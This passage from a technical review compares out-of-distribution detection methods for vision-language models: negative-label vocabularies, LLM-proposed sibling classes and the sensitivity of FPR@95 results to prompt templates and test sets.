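| The 522 true labels | 33.6% | 6.0% | 13.8% |

In EOE (Cao et al., 2024), a language model receives the whole list of ID names and generates plausible outlier classes. To get the siblings, Rozumnyi and colleagues instead took each ID class separately and asked GPT-5.4 for 20 things that people could easily confuse with it in a photograph, such as other species at the same taxonomic level. They removed any answer that matched an ImageNet name or one of its WordNet synonyms.

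The siblings beat the WordNet words on all eight models. The result depends on whether the list contains a name close to the object in the picture. The larger number of siblings doesn't explain the difference, since adding the WordNet words to them left the average almost unchanged, and adding 20,000 WordNet words instead of 5,000 raised it to 62.8%. With siblings, SigLIP2-g still accepted 51.3% of the images, though this was well below the 64.4% accepted by the best classifier trained on ImageNet labels.

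The last row is a bound, not a usable detector, because it requires the names of the classes in the test set. A user who knew that only these 522 classes would turn up could add them to the classifier. The list also contains no distractors. A list of everything a camera might encounter would be far longer, and each extra name could match some ID images by accident.

The true labels also make the task look somewhat easier than it is, because the set leaves out every image that the annotators could not name. But the 13.8% bound applies only to this scoring rule and these models, and better wording or a better model might reduce it. CLIP-B/16 accepts a third of the images even with the right names, so its features, unlike SigLIP2-g's, are also inadequate.

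The best vocabulary depends on the test set. The next table shows FPR@95 figures from Rozumnyi and colleagues. The first column of results is the average over eight ImageNet classifiers, each with its best of 21 detectors, and the other columns are averages over the eight VLMs.

| Test set | ImageNet classifiers | MCM | WordNet | Siblings | Both | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fi-ImageNet-1K | 69.7% | 79.7% | 74.6% | 58.6% | 58.8% | 13.8% |
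| NINCO | 27.9% | 60.9% | 44.9% | 50.4% | 40.7% | 5.3% |
| SSB-hard | 49.0% | 78.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% | 57.6% | 22.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 36.6% | 65.7% | 66.3% | 55.5% | 53.6% | 17.0% |
| iNaturalist | 5.0% | 41.8% | 1.2% | 40.4% | 5.2% | not available |
| Textures | 24.9% | 55.3% | 66.4% | 72.4% | 67.9% | 7.5% |

Using WordNet words as labels gives near-perfect detection on iNaturalist, probably because WordNet lists many plants, while using the siblings of ImageNet classes barely helps there. The combined list works best on NINCO, SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD, but on those three sets ordinary ImageNet classifiers do better than VLMs with any of the lists a user could build. The comparison favours the classifiers because it picks the best of 21 detectors for each classifier, but the gap on NINCO is nearly 13 points. So far, text labels have a clear advantage for close classes only on Fi-ImageNet-1K.

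### Textures

VLM detectors are poor at rejecting surface patterns. With MCM, Ming and colleagues measured an FPR@95 on Textures of 57.8% for CLIP-B/16 and 59.9% for CLIP-L/14, so the larger model did no better. In *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) plotted CLIP's image vectors in two dimensions and found that the Textures images lay close to the ImageNet ones. A two-dimensional plot loses most of the structure of the full space, but this closeness is consistent with the high error rates.

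Studies disagree about whether WordNet words help here. Jiang and colleagues found that NegLabel cut the rate on Textures from 58.5% to 43.6% with CLIP-B/16, but in the table above, WordNet words raised it from 55.3% to 66.4%. The number of words can't explain the difference, because Jiang and colleagues got 44.3% with 5,000 words.

The template around the names is a more likely cause. Jiang and colleagues used "The nice <label>.", and when they switched to "A photo of a <label>.", the error rate on Textures rose from 43.6% to 72.1%. On iNaturalist it hardly changed (1.9% and 1.7%). Rozumnyi and colleagues averaged eight templates, most of them variants of "a photo of a". Jiang and colleagues suggest that neutral words make the negative labels too similar to the ID names. Grammar may also contribute, since the WordNet list includes adjectives, and few captions read "a photo of a striped".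 Either way, the detector is fragile if changing a few words of the template shifts its error rate by 28 points. Lee and colleagues also found that VLM detectors tolerate image noise but are very sensitive to prompt wording.

Pattern words can make a large difference. The average FPR@95 on Textures was 7.5% with the correct texture labels as the negative vocabulary. A striped fabric that matches "zebra" fairly well presumably matches "striped" better.

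But the same words also reject images that show training classes. The audit described earlier found an ImageNet object in 25.6% of the Textures images. Even if every accepted image were one of these, a rate of 7.5% would mean that the detector rejected about 71% of them. For example, "honeycombed" describes a real honeycomb about as well as "honeycomb" does. If both have a similarity of 0.30, the score is 0.5, whether the picture shows a beehive or a tiled wall. The 7.5% rate therefore overstates how well pattern words separate patterns from objects.

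FPR@95 on a clean test set would not reveal this problem either. The threshold always rejects 5% of the ID images, which is about 2,400 of the 48,365 that Rozumnyi and colleagues used, or enough to include every image of nearly 50 classes. A detector with pattern words could reject every image of zebras, honeycombs and spider webs and still have a very low FPR@95. The rejection rate of each patterned class would show whether this happens, but neither study reports it.

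### Language models that propose classes or judge images

A language model's suggestions depend heavily on the prompt. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested the three prompts that come with EOE. On the fine-grained images, the prompt for object species missing from the dataset lowered the FPR@95 from MCM's 83.1% to 71.4%. The "near-OOD" prompt, despite its name, raised it from the same baseline to 94.9%. This prompt specifies things that look similar but belong to a different group, so another wild cat is not a valid answer for "lynx". On Textures, none of the three prompts beat MCM.

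Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Also You Need*, used LLaVA, a language model that also accepts images. For close classes, their method, MM-OOD, gives LLaVA the name and a typical picture of each ID class and asks for similar-looking classes. For remote classes, showing the picture made the suggestions too similar to it, so the model first suggests an outlier class, an image generator draws it, and LLaVA proposes a final name based on the drawing. The score subtracts a quarter of the highest outlier probability from the highest ID probability.

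The gains are largest on small problems. With 10 ImageNet classes as ID and 20 similar classes as OOD, the FPR@95 was 3.8%, compared with 7.0% for EOE and 5.7% for MCM. With the roles reversed, it was 5.2%, compared with 6.4% for EOE and 9.1% for MCM. Using the true labels gave 0.2% in both cases, so even here most of the remaining error comes from missing names.

On the full ImageNet-1K, MM-OOD improved on EOE by only 0.6 to 0.9 points on average over the four usual OOD sets. On Textures, the best result from either method was EOE's 53.6%. These differences are too small to mean much. When Rozumnyi and colleagues generated EOE's classes 30 times, the standard deviation on Textures was at least 3.2 points, although they used a different language model. MM-OOD's best average on ImageNet-1K, 57.3%, is worse than the 42.7% that Ming and colleagues report for plain MCM with the same type of encoder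 on the same four sources.

*Retrieval-Augmented Prompt for OOD Detection* (Han, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead uses images to choose negative words. The method crops patches from a few ID photographs, treats the patches least similar to any ID name as outliers, and finds WordNet words that match them. During use, it adds negative words that match images it has confidently rejected. With one training image per class, this lowered the average FPR@95 on ImageNet-1K by 7 points compared with earlier methods.

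The approach may help less with close classes. The least lynx-like patches of a lynx photograph probably show grass or rock, so they produce words for backgrounds. Adding words during use could eventually supply "black-footed cat", but only after the detector has confidently rejected such a cat, which it struggles to do. If the detector wrongly rejects a lynx, it may add a word that makes it reject more lynxes.

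A multimodal language model could also judge the image directly. Rozumnyi and colleagues did something similar when they gave their annotators GPT-5.4 descriptions, but they do not report how often the descriptions were right. Fi-ImageNet-1K would not be a neutral test of GPT-5.4, because the annotators had seen its descriptions when they chose the labels.

ZOC (2022), an older version of the idea, did badly on ImageNet. It uses a trained captioner to suggest names for each test image and adds them as negative labels. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, it accepted 85.2% of OOD images as ID on average, and 98.9% of the Textures images. Today's multimodal models describe images far better, so we can't infer much from this result about how they would perform. They would still need to produce a graded score, because a yes-or-no answer can't be adjusted to accept 95% of the ID images.

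### Rankings that change with the ID classes

De la Jara and colleagues tested whether the best detector on ImageNet is also the best elsewhere. They ran seven detectors on CLIP with 17 ID datasets and repeated much of the comparison on two other VLMs. Every detector had an FPR@95 above 80% on at least one ID dataset. Among detectors that use no outside vocabulary, changing only the VLM changed which one was best in 7 of 13 cases.

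NegLabel beat MCM by 13.1 points on ImageNet but was 6.8 points worse on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 points worse on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The words it selected for other ID datasets overlapped with those for ImageNet by 89.5% to 93.0%, so the selection adapts very little to the task. A vocabulary that suits ImageNet may contain few words that help distinguish digits from other images.

MCM has a different weakness. Like MSP, it ignores the overall level of the similarities. Suppose the ID classes are 200 bird species. A photograph of one of them might have a similarity of 0.32 to the right name and 0.27 to the average bird name. A photograph of a car might have a similarity of 0.20 to the closest bird name and 0.15 to the average one. The gap is 0.05 in both cases, so MCM can't tell the photographs apart, although the highest similarity separates them easily. On CUB-200, a dataset of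 200 bird species, the FPR@95 was 23% for MCM and 2% for the highest similarity. On ImageNet, MCM has the lower FPR@95 of the two.

To address this, De la Jara and colleagues convert a detector's score, the level and the lead into percentiles among ID images, and use the lowest of the three. On ImageNet-1K, this cut MCM's FPR@95 from 60.0% to 53.9% but left NegLabel's almost unchanged (46.2% and 46.0%). The method makes choosing a detector for a new task less risky, but it probably does little for close classes, since a black-footed cat can match "lynx" both strongly and much better than it matches the other names.

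### Overlapping names and familiar classes

Negative labels for close classes can easily describe ID images too. A bobcat is a kind of lynx, so a photograph of one is ID. If a language model proposed "bobcat" as a sibling of "lynx", a filter for exact names and synonyms would not remove it. A bobcat photograph with a similarity of 0.30 to "lynx" and 0.33 to "bobcat" would score 0.05, and the detector would probably reject it because the more specific name fits better.

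Overlap may explain why adding siblings eventually stopped helping on Fi-ImageNet-1K, where the average FPR@95 levelled off near 59% with 20 to 40 siblings per class and rose to 60.9% with all available siblings, about 74 per class. On NINCO, it kept falling, from 49.9% with 5 siblings to 40.6% with 60. Remote words are less likely to overlap, but they also miss the close classes. Adding "bobcat" to the ID names could reduce the problem, but someone would have to check the proposed labels against the intended meaning of each class.

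A VLM may also have seen the "unseen" classes in training. Ming and colleagues define OOD relative to the list of ID names, not to the data the model trained on. CLIP's 400 million captioned training pictures may well include black-footed cats with their correct name. Some VLMs could also have trained on the test images themselves, since ImageNet's pictures came from the web. Rozumnyi and colleagues do not measure either kind of overlap for their eight models.

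As with other pretrained models, this prior knowledge is useful in practice but limits what the results show about unfamiliar objects. A negative label works only if the text encoder has learned what the name refers to, and the low error rates with true labels were measured on classes that already have names. Testing on species or products that first appeared after a model's training data ended would show how much performance depends on having seen the class before.
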